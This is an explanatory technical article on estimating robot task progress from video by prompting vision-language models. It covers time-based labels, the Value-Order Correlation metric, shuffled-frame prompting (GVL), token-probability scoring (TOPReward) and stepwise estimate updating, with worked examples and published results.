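# Estimating task progress from video by prompting generative vision-language models

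## What task progress is and why it is used as a reward

Task progress is the share of an instructed task that a robot has completed, written as a number from 0 at the start to 1 when the task is done. Estimating it from video means assigning a number to each camera image. Researchers in robot learning want these numbers mainly because they can serve as a reward, the signal from which a robot learns by trial and error. One way to get them without a specially trained model is to show the images to a general-purpose vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes in pictures and text, and ask it what percentage of the task is complete.

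### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A robot with two arms might be given the instruction "fold the dress". Its policy is the rule that chooses its next movement from what the cameras show, and in current systems this is usually a large neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, and often actions, from one attempt at the task. An expert demonstration is a successful trajectory, which in most datasets a person produced by operating the arms remotely. A policy can learn by copying demonstrations, but then at best it matches the people who made them. Reinforcement learning can improve on this by letting the policy practise and adjusting it to collect more reward.

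The simplest reward is sparse: 1 if the dress ends up folded, 0 if it does not. This gives a robot very little to learn from. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a laundry-folding robot from the company Physical Intelligence that had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt, with arms that took commands 50 times a second. One attempt could therefore involve 10,000 commands but produce only one reward. If the shirt ends up in a heap, that reward does not show whether the first fold went wrong or the last. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem: a success signal at the end cannot separate an action that advanced the task from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work. On long tasks, a beginner policy may also never succeed, and so never receive a reward of 1.

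A dense reward gives a number at every step. In a simulator, engineers can write the reward formula by hand because the program stores the position of every object. For a real object, such as a dress, the position is not directly available, and each new task needs a new formula.

The last standard term is the value function, which gives the total future reward expected from a given state. With a sensible reward, a half-folded dress has a higher value than a crumpled one. If the value rises after a movement, the movement probably helped, so changes in value can be used to grade individual actions. Someone who could determine the value from each video frame could use it to build a dense reward for any task.

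### Progress as rescaled time

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), a prompting method that uses shuffled frames. The paper defines task progress as a value function that takes an observation and a goal and returns a number between 0 and 1. For an expert demonstration of T frames, progress at frame t is t/T, so frame 150 of a 300-frame demonstration has progress 0.5.

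The definition looks arbitrary, but it follows from an ordinary value function. Charge the robot one point for every step until the dress is folded, so that the reward is −1 per step and 0 at the moment of success. An expert who finishes at step T still has T − t steps to go at step t, so the future reward from there is

V(t) = −(T − t).

This rises from −T at the start to 0 at the end. Dividing it by T and adding 1 gives t/T. On an expert demonstration, progress is therefore the negative of the time remaining, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The derivation leaves out discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ below 1, the value would be −(1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γ), which still rises at every step but by unequal amounts.

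Both versions of the quantity are in use. The training target in *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) is normalised time minus 1, the intermediate quantity in the derivation, which reaches 0 at completion. Amin and colleagues train a value function for π∗0.6 on the steps remaining, with the same reward of −1 per step and a large extra penalty when an episode ends in failure. They also scale the result to between −1 and 0, but divide by the longest episode recorded for the task instead of each episode's own length.

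The choice of divisor has consequences, which two invented recordings make plain. In the first, an operator folds the dress in 240 steps and has the first fold in place at step 60. In the second, the operator also has the first fold in place at step 60, then loses the hem and lays the cloth out again. The fold is back at step 120, and the remaining work takes 180 steps, as it did in the first recording. The total is 300. Here is what each scheme assigns to the same physical state, a dress with one fold in it:

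| Moment | t/T | Steps remaining | Steps remaining as a value, divided by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recording, step 60 | 0.25 | 180 | −0.45 |
| Second recording, step 60, before the slip | 0.20 | 240 | −0.60 |
| Second recording, step 120, after the repair | 0.40 | 180 | −0.45 |

Unlike t/T, a common divisor makes the first and third rows agree. It does not fix the second row, where a good fold gets a low value because of a later mistake. Both labels also keep rising during the slip, even though the cloth is not getting more folded.

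A true value function would behave differently because it is an expectation over all the outcomes that could follow from a state, whereas each recording shows only one. A network trained on many recordings tends towards predicting the average across them, so the value function of Amin and colleagues can drop when a robot makes a mistake, even though the training labels within each episode only increase.

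### When the label is wrong

As a measure of work done, t/T is accurate only if the operator works steadily and wastes nothing. If the arms hang still for two seconds, the label still rises. A fumble causes a more serious error because it can undo earlier work. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows a real recording in which a robot is smoothing a garment when its grasp slips and the wrinkles come back, while the time-based label keeps rising in a straight line. The paper also points out that a reward computed from differences between these labels gives good and clumsy movements identical credit, because the label rises by H/T over any stretch of H steps.

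Differences between recordings also make the labels inconsistent. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when flattening a T-shirt takes a few movements in one demonstration and many in another, the same fully flattened shirt can receive a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A model trained on those labels has to fit different values to the same state of the shirt.

How often this matters depends heavily on the task. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) marked execution errors, such as empty grasps and dropped objects, in two sets of successful recordings. They found 18 error intervals in 1,953 expert demonstrations of moving and flipping parcels, well under 0.1% of the frames. Recordings of scanning and storing medicine bottles had 400 intervals, around 3% of the frames, though that set included some episodes in which a policy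 acted and a person corrected it. Setbacks appear more common with cloth. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 13.4% of frames in their folding data come just before a loss of progress, measured over roughly the next 1.7 seconds. That figure depends on their own correction method, since there is no ground truth for how folded a garment is, and it includes smaller setbacks than a dropped bottle. For short tasks with rigid objects, t/T is probably close enough. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) study demonstrations full of hesitation and second attempts and call t/T a coarse estimate, which seems fair.

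The formula t/T also gives wrong values for failed attempts. If a robot drops the dress on the floor and stops, t = T at that point, so the formula gives a progress of 1, as if the task were complete. During a live attempt, T is unknown. Timestamps can therefore label finished successes, but a reward for a learning robot has to come from what the images show. A progress estimator is useful only where its estimates differ from those based on elapsed time.

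### Reading progress from images

Two kinds of vision-language model (VLM) can estimate progress from video. A contrastive model has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and another that does the same for a sentence. CLIP is the best-known example. Training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The trained model can only score how well an image and a text match. A generative VLM writes text in reply to images and text, so it can answer a question, give a percentage or describe a frame. The two kinds differ in their outputs but can share components. Flamingo, an early generative VLM, connects a contrastively trained image encoder to a language model.

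Before researchers prompted generative models for progress percentages, they mostly measured progress as a distance between embeddings. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) values each frame by its similarity to the goal, which can be a sentence or a picture of the finished result. CLIP training alone works poorly for this because it matches a caption to a video's final frame and ignores the earlier ones. LIV adds a training objective that ties similarity to the order of events, learned from about 90,000 clips of people working in kitchens. The change in similarity from one frame to the next can then serve as a dense reward, a form of potential-based shaping. However, LIV transferred poorly to robot videos from dozens of laboratories, where Ma, Hejna and colleagues later found that its scores against written goals were no better than random.

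A second line of work asked generative models the simpler question of whether a task had succeeded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo on clips in which human raters had marked the moment of success. Each clip held eight frames covering about seven seconds, and the model answered yes or no to questions such as "Did the robot successfully fold the dress?" For the robot tasks, they counted an episode as a success if the answer was no for the first clip and yes for the last. The approach was more robust than purpose-built detectors to camera movement and changes in wording. As a reward, though, its output is still sparse, because the answer stays no until the robot has finished folding.

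Estimating progress per frame is harder than checking for success, because the model must judge how far along a half-finished task is instead of comparing it with the end state. Zhang and colleagues add that the right answer may depend on what happened earlier, which a single frame may not show. There is evidence that a model can be good at recognising finished attempts but a poor source of step-by-step reward. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. RoboReward, a model fine-tuned to grade episodes from 1 to 5, was among the best at identifying completed attempts by its final score, with about twice as many full successes in the top tenth of its ranking as in a random tenth. But it was the worst of the specialised models at detecting lost progress, partly because five grades are too coarse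 to register most changes.

Prompting a generative VLM for completion percentages is meant to provide a step-by-step reward signal. The model can take a whole video and the task instruction as input, which lets it compare frames, and it needs no further training on robot data.

### Value-Order Correlation

Comparing progress estimators across hundreds of tasks requires a way to score them without labelling every frame by hand. For this, Ma, Hejna and colleagues proposed Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted progress values and the true time order of the frames. Later frames of an expert demonstration should have higher progress, so a good estimator should score close to 1. A score near 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the order, and −1 means they reverse it exactly.

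Suppose a model looks at five frames of the dress being folded and returns 0, 24, 20, 79 and 100, listed here in the order in which the frames occurred:

| Frame | Predicted progress (%) | Rank of prediction | Difference from true position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 79 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's formula for the rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of frames. Here S = 2 and n = 5, which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The formula holds when no two predictions are equal. If the model gives two frames the same percentage, the usual convention is to give both the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, then compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

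The score uses only the order of the predictions, so 0, 2, 1, 3 and 100 would also score 0.9, even though they put the dress at 3% complete one frame before the end and would behave very differently as a reward. The effect of a mistake also depends on the number of frames. Swapping two neighbours lowers the score by 0.1 with five frames, but by less than 0.001 with the 30 that Ma, Hejna and colleagues sample from each video. Some papers use the same name for a different calculation. Liang and colleagues use the Pearson correlation, which works on the raw values and would give the five predictions in the table a score of about 0.95.

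A VOC score depends on both the estimator and the video. Ma, Hejna and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of a poor recording when they trust the estimator, perhaps one with repeated attempts or a badly placed camera, and as a sign of a faulty estimator when they trust the recordings. When both are open to doubt, a low score could come from either. A high score is not conclusive either, because any estimates that simply rise with the frame number score a perfect 1.

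## Asking a model to score shuffled frames

When a VLM sees the frames of a robot video in order and has to give a completion percentage for each, it tends to write numbers that rise steadily to 100, whether or not the robot is making progress. On an expert demonstration, those numbers give a perfect VOC. Ma and colleagues designed GVL to prevent this by shuffling the frames first, so that the model has to judge progress from the content of each frame.

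### The procedure

GVL needs a finished recording, a short instruction and a VLM that accepts a few dozen images at once. There is no training. To run it:

1. Sample 30 frames from the whole recording.
2. Put the first frame at the top of the prompt and state that the task is 0% complete there.
3. Shuffle the other 29 frames and number them in their new order.
4. Ask for a short description of each frame, followed by a whole-number percentage.
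5. Read the percentages out of the reply and put them back in recording order.

Ma and colleagues fixed the number of frames because robot datasets differ in length and frame rate, and they wanted scores they could compare.

The prompt in the GVL paper's appendix tells the model to act as an expert roboticist and predict completion percentages for a named task, where 100 means the task is finished. It warns that the frames are in random order, so the model should attend to each one individually. The prompt then shows the initial scene with its value of 0, repeats the request with the reply format, and ends with the numbered images. In *ROVER*, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) reran GVL with a slightly different prompt, which adds that the robot's skill is unknown and that it may move away from the goal. It also asks for a negative percentage when a frame is further from the goal than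 the first one. This change seems sensible because, on the original scale, a robot that knocks the dress off the table can score no lower than one that has not started.

In symbols, with o₁ to o₃₀ for the sampled frames, ℓ for the instruction and σ for a random shuffle of the numbers 2 to 30, the model computes

(v_σ(2), …, v_σ(30)) = VLM(o_σ(2), …, o_σ(30); ℓ, o₁),

where each v is the estimated progress at one frame.

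The five dress-folding frames from the VOC example can show what the shuffle does. Suppose the fixed first frame comes first and the others follow in the order 4, 2, 5, 3. One model answers from the pictures. Another ignores them and counts upwards through the list:

| Position in the prompt | True frame | Answer from the pictures (%) | Answer from counting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scene | 1 | 0 (given) | 0 (given) |
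| 1 | 4 | 79 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 100 |

Back in recording order, the answers from the pictures read 0, 24, 20, 79, 100, the sequence that scored 0.9. The counted answers read 0, 50, 100, 25, 75, and over the four shuffled frames their rank correlation with time is exactly 0. With the frames in order, the same counting would have scored 1. (Including the first frame, whose value the prompt gives away, would lift the 0 to 0.5. With 30 frames this free point adds only about 0.1 on average.)

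### One reply for the whole video

A generative VLM writes its reply one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. When it writes the percentage for the twelfth frame in the list, it can use all 30 images and its eleven earlier answers. Ma and colleagues wanted this to make the estimates consistent. On an expert demonstration, the values of neighbouring frames are related, since every step towards the goal leaves one fewer to go. Engineers normally train a value network to satisfy that relation, known as the Bellman equation, which keeps its estimates roughly consistent even when it sees one frame at a time. General-purpose VLMs get no such training. If a VLM scored 30 frames in 30 separate conversations, it might give 50% to a half-folded dress and 40% to the same dress with another fold in it. Within a single reply, it can compare the images, and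 it is less likely to give a frame 50% if it has already given 50% to a less advanced one.

To test this, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model they used for most of their results, about one frame at a time. The frames came from RT-1, a large set of single-arm robot demonstrations. Average VOC was −0.08, against 0.74 for the full method. The test removes both the other images and the model's earlier answers, so it cannot show which of them matters. Seeing the rest of the video might account for the whole difference. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports that 14 newer VLMs also struggled to place a single observation reliably, even though each question included a demonstration of the task.

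The descriptions matter too, because the model writes each one before its percentage. Schroeder and colleagues found that false descriptions became more common on the same kinds of video as bad percentages, and they suggest that the false descriptions cause the bad percentages. This is plausible, because a model that has just written that the gripper is holding the mug will probably not give a percentage that implies an empty gripper.

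### Why the order has to go

Ma and colleagues suspect that VLMs learn the shortcut of predicting steadily rising progress from their training videos, which come in chronological order with captions and questions attached, so that the order becomes a cue. They did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that most videos of someone doing a task end with the task done, so a line from 0 to 100 is a good guess even if the model makes little use of the frames.

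The effects of the shortcut were clear in two of their experiments. In the first, they ran a trained policy that succeeded roughly half the time on each of six simulated two-armed tasks. When the frames were shuffled, VOC separated successful attempts from failed ones reasonably well, and the scores for failed attempts spread over the whole range. When the frames stayed in order, the score distributions for successes and failures looked largely the same.

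The second experiment paired videos of each of 13 real two-armed tasks with all 13 instructions, only one of which was right for that task. With shuffling, the matching instruction got the highest average VOC on 9 of the 13 tasks, where chance would give about one. For many of the wrong pairings, the model output a statement that the frames and the instruction were unrelated instead of percentages. Without shuffling, VOC was high whatever the instruction.

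The first frame stays fixed because many robot videos make equal sense backwards. Some instructions settle the direction, as "fold the dress" does. But given "move the cup to the other plate" and a set of shuffled frames, nobody could tell which plate the cup started on. Knowing which frame came first resolves this, but it does not help with wiping or stirring, where much the same image keeps recurring.

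VLMs can still understand a video surprisingly well after its frames are shuffled. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two sizes of the open model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their original accuracy on nine video benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. It attributes this to the models' knowledge of how common events usually go, which lets them fill in the context from isolated frames. In progress estimation, a model that knows how dress folding normally goes can put the frames back in order, but it may also interpret an attempt that went wrong as if it had gone normally.

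Shuffling stops a model from reading progress off the list positions, but the model can still infer the likely order from the pictures and give later frames higher scores. Schroeder and colleagues found signs of this. They inserted random movements into simulated kitchen demonstrations, which gave them 543 videos of 27 tasks, and calculated true progress from the positions of the objects. As the share of random movements grew, true progress became less correlated with the frame number. But GVL's estimates followed the frame number about as closely in the worst videos as in the best, and so did estimates from ordered frames.

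Models also differ in how they treat ordered frames. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) found the same over-reliance on order in GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models, and used shuffled frames from then on. *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result for Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The test videos were about 32 frames long and showed a simulated robot moving one of two objects. The model did better with the frames in order than with shuffled ones. Its VOC was only 0.64, so it was not simply counting upwards, and when the instruction named the wrong object, its estimates rose during only about a tenth of the video.

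When the same model scored longer recordings in order, averaging 390 frames, its estimates did not change across 95% of all ten-step stretches. Rounding to whole percentages cannot explain this, because ten steps out of 390 should add about 2.6 points. Shuffling the frames lowered the share of unchanged stretches to 70.5%, but using the estimates to select training data still worked worse than not selecting at all. Hu and colleagues gave the model every frame instead of a sample of 30, and asking for hundreds of numbers in one reply may be the larger problem.

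### Results on one-armed robots

For their main test in 2024, Ma and colleagues ran GVL without solved examples on 1,000 recordings, 20 from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot data from many laboratories. Where a dataset had no written instructions, they used the last frame as a picture of the goal. Most scores were well above zero. GVL scored much higher than LIV, the embedding-based method, with written goals, but only slightly higher with picture goals. Picture goals make the task easier for LIV because frames look more and more like the final frame as a video approaches it, so image similarity alone produces a rising curve.

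The averages for single datasets vary enormously. Schroeder and colleagues later repeated the exercise with their own prompt and a fresh sample of 20 videos per dataset, measuring correlation with frame number:

| Dataset | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Ma and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4o, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a fridge (University of Tokyo) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
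| RT-1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| QT-Opt | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| RoboNet | −0.85 | −0.21 | 0.24 |

The first three consist of human demonstrations, and the rerun agrees closely with the original on them. Robots collected the data in QT-Opt and RoboNet by themselves, and much of it is scripted or random movement with little progress, so low scores make sense.

A model could average −0.85 by misjudging progress only if it put nearly every video in nearly reverse order. Ma and colleagues mention in their appendix that refusals and wrongly formatted replies show up as a tall bar at −1.0, and that the two models differ mainly in how often they give such replies. RoboNet's average therefore probably reflects failed replies more than the model's judgement of the videos, which would also explain why it changes by more than a full point when GPT-4o is used instead. Anyone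 who uses these averages to rank datasets should count the failed replies separately.

### Two-armed tasks and solved examples

GVL did much worse on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues collected two demonstrations of each of 250 household tasks on ALOHA, a remotely operated two-armed robot. The tasks included taking three gears off a board one after another, hanging a T-shirt on a rack and folding a dress into eighths. Just over 60% of the 500 videos got a positive VOC, and the median was 0.12, which is close to chance. Random guesses would have a median near 0, or near 0.1 if the free first frame counts towards the score, and individual videos would scatter by about 0.19 on either side.

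The solution was in-context learning, which means putting solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Each example is another recording with its frames shuffled and every frame labeled with the same imperfect measure, t/T, as a percentage. With one extra demonstration of the same task in the prompt, 90% of the videos scored above zero and the median score rose to 0.37. On 13 tasks with more than 500 demonstrations each, Ma and colleagues used up to five examples, or 150 labeled images, and the average score kept improving.

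A same-task example could help simply by letting the model find the most similar picture and copy its percentage, much as LIV compares images. This would not require a better understanding of the task. Two further tests suggest that copying is probably not the only reason examples help. An example in which a person did the task by hand also improved the scores for robot videos, although the pictures look quite different. A robot example of an unrelated task helped too, but less than one of the same task. Ma and colleagues think the unrelated example still conveys the reply format and a general idea of progress, which suggests that part of the benefit has little to do with the task itself.

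Ma and colleagues repeated the two-armed test from all four of the robot's cameras. Without examples, the camera facing the table did best on average, perhaps because its pictures look most like the ordinary photographs in a VLM's training data. Adding one example improved the results from every camera. In Schroeder and colleagues' simulated kitchens, however, all methods did best with the camera on the robot's wrist. The fixed cameras to the robot's left and right probably lost sight of the object or the gripper at times. No camera seems to be a safe default, so each available one is worth trying on a few recordings.

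### What the shuffle costs

GVL can score only a finished recording. The model sees later frames while it scores earlier ones, so its estimates are not causal (based only on the frames seen so far), and a robot cannot receive them as rewards during an attempt. Ma and colleagues instead used GVL after the attempts, to detect successes and to filter or weight recorded training data.

One could rerun GVL during an attempt on the frames recorded so far. Doing this at 30 moments would mean sending 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 images instead of 30. The scores would also shift as the attempt went on, because each frame's score depends on the other frames in the batch. A dress with one fold in it might get 60% when it is the most advanced frame in the batch, then 25% once the batch includes the finished dress. Identical states in different recordings can also get different scores because one attempt later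 succeeded and the other did not, whereas a reward should depend on what the robot has done up to that point. The random order adds noise too. Averaging over several shuffles should reduce it, but would take several times as many queries.

Speed would be an obstacle even without these problems. In a simulated live test in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), with five queries a second, slow models' answers were often out of date by the time they arrived. The paper presents estimating completion percentages and unshuffling frames as skills of Google's robotics model, but its measurements cover only the simpler yes-or-no question of success.

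Longer batches also make the estimates worse. Schroeder and colleagues found that GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro lost accuracy when given more than ten frames, especially when the robot was making a mistake. Raising the number of frames from 30 to 240 for the same pick-and-place videos made the estimates significantly worse. More frames would be useful for a dense reward, since 30 frames from a 200-second attempt leave almost seven seconds between estimates. Schroeder and colleagues' own method shows the model three frames at a time, in order. Another method, TOPReward, estimates progress from token probabilities instead of written percentages.

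### Open-weight models

Ma and colleagues relied on commercial models, which are costly to run over large datasets and can change without notice. Budzianowski and colleagues tested whether open-weight models could do the same job. They took 50 recordings from each of four Open X-Embodiment datasets and cut the number of frames to 15, because some of the models could not handle longer prompts. Each model answered once without examples and once with two. The table gives a selection from their results, with averages that weight the four datasets equally:

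| Model | Door opening, no examples | Average of four datasets, no examples | Average of four datasets, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

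Budzianowski and colleagues report that the open models reach 60–70% of the closed models' performance. In the table's averages, the best open model reaches about 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without examples and 56% with two, which is at or just below the bottom of that range. The gap depends heavily on the dataset. For door opening with two examples, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.82 against Gemini's 0.97, while on recordings of a robot playing in a toy kitchen, no open model scored above 0.15.

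Within each model family, larger models did better, but GLM and MiMo, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on average than models three times as large. The smallest models often gave malformed answers. Without examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so for 38 of the 50 videos on three of the four datasets.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking matters less now than the pattern. Scores also don't carry over well between studies. On one Berkeley dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.83 in Ma and colleagues' study and 0.41 here, with half as many frames, a different sample of videos and a slightly longer prompt. OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* states that its goal is agreement with true progress, which nobody can observe directly, rather than just the highest score.

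Public datasets may also have ended up in the models' training data. To rule this out, Budzianowski and colleagues recorded two private datasets of an electronics assembly job whose parts must fit to within a millimetre. One shows human hands doing the job and the other shows two robot arms. Without examples, the models as a group scored at or below chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.05 on one dataset and 0.18 on the other. With two solved examples, Gemini's scores rose to 0.66 and 0.74, a far larger gain than on any of the public datasets, while most of the open models stayed below 0.4.

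## Asking with ordered video, reference demonstrations or token probabilities

GVL needs a finished recording, and most open-weight models perform poorly with it. Four other ways of prompting avoid at least one of these problems. Each prompts the model for one estimate at a time and uses only frames the robot has already recorded, so the estimates are causal and the model has no list of frames to count through. These methods need more calls to the model than GVL does, about 30 instead of one for a curve of 30 estimates.

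### The probability of "True"

Before a VLM writes anything, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use one of these probabilities as the estimate, so the model never has to write a number. The procedure is:

1. Show the model the video from the start up to time t, with the frames in order.
2. Add a sentence stating that the video shows a robot completing the instructed task, and ask whether the statement is true.
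3. Read off the probability that the next token is "True", and take its logarithm.
4. Repeat with longer stretches of the video to get a curve.

In symbols, with o₁ to o_t for the frames so far and ℓ for the instruction,

r_t = log p("True" | o₁, …, o_t; ℓ).

Each point on the curve takes one pass through the model, which stops before writing any text.

The question asks whether the task is complete, not how far it has progressed, so the right answer for a half-folded dress is "False". The method relies on the probability of "True" rising gradually as the video shows more of what a completed task would contain. That probability is tiny for most of an attempt, so it matters that the method takes the logarithm. On a log scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

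Log-probabilities run from minus infinity to 0, so Chen and colleagues rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1:

s_t = (r_t − min r) / (max r − min r),

where the minimum and maximum are over the whole video. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Two invented attempts at folding a dress show what this does. They are identical up to the third point, after which one succeeds and the other stalls:

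| Point | Success: probability of "True" | Success: r | Success: rescaled | Stalled: probability of "True" | Stalled: r | Stalled: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.010 | −4.6 | 0.36 | 0.010 | −4.6 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.008 | −4.8 | 0.33 | 0.008 | −4.8 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.150 | −1.9 | 0.78 | 0.015 | −4.2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.600 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.020 | −3.9 | 1 |

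The rescaled value at point 2 depends on what happened later, so a robot could not receive it during the attempt. Rescaling also makes the stalled attempt finish at 1, as if the dress were folded. The raw scores have neither problem, and Chen and colleagues reserve the rescaled ones for plots and for comparison with annotated progress. Rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change VOC, which is 0.9 for both attempts in the table.

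Raw scores are harder to interpret, though. For 150 successful recordings, the score of the full video averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, corresponding to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The instruction clearly affects the score, but the model typically gives "True" a probability well below one half even when the video shows a success. Choosing a cut-off for "done" therefore requires scoring some known successes and failures first.

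### Why open models improve and Gemini does not

Chen and colleagues compared their method with GVL on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, with 20 recordings from each. The average VOC was:

| Model | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Molmo2-8B (open) | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.572 | 0.430 |

With TOPReward, an 8-billion-parameter model did much better than Gemini did with either method. It also slightly outscored Robometer-4B, a model trained to produce robot rewards, which reached 0.838. Results were similar on ManiRewardBench, a set of recordings that Chen and colleagues collected from four kinds of robot arm. On its 497 successful recordings, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.316 with GVL and 0.942 with TOPReward. Annotators had marked where each subtask began and ended, so the estimated values could be checked as well as their order. The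 average error fell from 0.39 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger model did not reliably help. Qwen3-VL-32B did slightly better than the 8B version on Open X-Embodiment (0.890) but worse on ManiRewardBench (0.864).

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that open models understand the videos well enough but are bad at writing the answer down. GVL requires a model to follow a long instruction, keep to a format and produce dozens of sensible numbers, which are different skills from understanding a video. Their breakdown by dataset gives this explanation some support. With GVL, Molmo2-8B averaged exactly 0.000 on most of the 33 datasets. Random guessing would produce scores scattered around zero, so the exact zeros suggest identical or unreadable answers.

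The comparison cannot prove this explanation, however, because TOPReward differs from GVL in more than the form of the answer. It also shows the model the frames in order and scores one moment at a time, and either change could account for part of the gain. Showing the frames in order also brings back the risk that the model responds to the length of the clip. This risk is real, since in later tests by another group, TOPReward's scores often kept rising while the video ran backwards.

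Gemini's lower score may come partly from the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. Google's interface for Gemini always adds this template, whereas Chen and colleagues leave it out for open models and let them continue the sentence. When the researchers added a template to the open models on three of the ManiRewardBench robots, average VOC fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. A drop of this size would be enough to explain Gemini's result.

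Adding the chat template lowered Qwen's score on the two-armed robot from 0.947 to 0.269, even though the video and the question stayed the same. This also weakens the idea that the probability of "True" directly reflects what the model has understood. Perhaps the template makes a chat-trained model strongly favor one answer, so the probability would change little as the task progresses, but the experiment does not show why the score drops. Chen and colleagues advise checking the prompt and the answer token for each model.

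They chose "True" because, of the tokens they compared, its probability differed most between successful and failed recordings. They also tried scoring the instruction itself by adding up the log-probabilities of its words after the video. That worked less well, probably because a model gives a high probability to any word that names something in view. If the instruction is to peel an apple and there is an apple on the table, "apple" is likely even before anyone touches it.

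### Updating the last estimate

Another approach is to give the model its own previous answer and ask what has changed. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOLE-R1* to get rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they compared with a reward model they had trained. At each step, they gave GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro the task, the previous and current frames, and its last estimate, and asked for a sentence or two of reasoning followed by a new percentage. The first frame counts as 0%.

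Each call includes the answer to the previous one, so the calls have to run one after another. On average, GPT-5 took 9.15 seconds per frame and Gemini took 8.05. At those rates, a 20-frame attempt takes about three minutes to score. The estimates are causal, but a robot that moves once a second would have to wait for them or receive its rewards after the attempt.

The more serious weakness is that errors carry forward. Schroeder and colleagues saw general-purpose models treat a hidden object as a lifted one. Suppose this happens early on, and the model answers 30% when the true figure is 10%. In the next pair of frames nothing much changes, so it answers 30% again. When the robot does lift the object, the estimate goes to 50% instead of 30%. How long the mistake lasts depends on how much the model corrects itself from the picture. If it removes a share a of the inherited error at each step,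 then after k steps an initial error e has shrunk to

e(1 − a)^k.

With a = 0.2, a 20-point error falls to under 7 points after five steps, but with a = 0 it never shrinks. Small biases also accumulate. If a model overestimates progress by one point for every pair of frames and the total is never corrected, the estimate is 30 points too high after 30 steps.

The prompt for Gemini is meant to increase this self-correction. It includes warnings that the previous value may be inaccurate and that progress can go down as well as up, and an instruction to give a cautious figure when unsure. GPT-5's prompt has none of these warnings. When training their own model, Schroeder and colleagues sometimes left out the previous estimate so that the model would not depend on it, which suggests they considered this a real problem. It is unclear how much the warnings help Gemini, because their comparison of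 prompts varied the cameras and frames but not the wording.

That comparison used ten simple simulated tasks and judged each prompt by how often a robot trained on the resulting rewards succeeded. The best prompt showed only the current and previous frames from an external camera. Adding the first frame or images from the robot's wrist camera made the results worse. In contrast, ROVER found that the wrist camera worked best in simulated kitchens, and GVL relies on the first frame as an anchor. A likely reason for the difference from GVL is that a stated previous estimate already supplies a starting point, so the first frame mostly adds clutter.

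Step-by-step prompting does not seem to fix the poor performance of open models. Schroeder and colleagues left general-purpose open VLMs out of their main comparison because robots trained on rewards from these models achieved no meaningful success.

### Placing one image against a demonstration

A model can compare the current image of the robot's attempt with a demonstration of the same task and output one progress percentage for that image. The demonstration is a row of pictures or a list of written steps, each with its percentage. Each call is independent, so an early mistake cannot affect later estimates, and many frames can be processed at once. The drawback is that a single image contains no history of the attempt.

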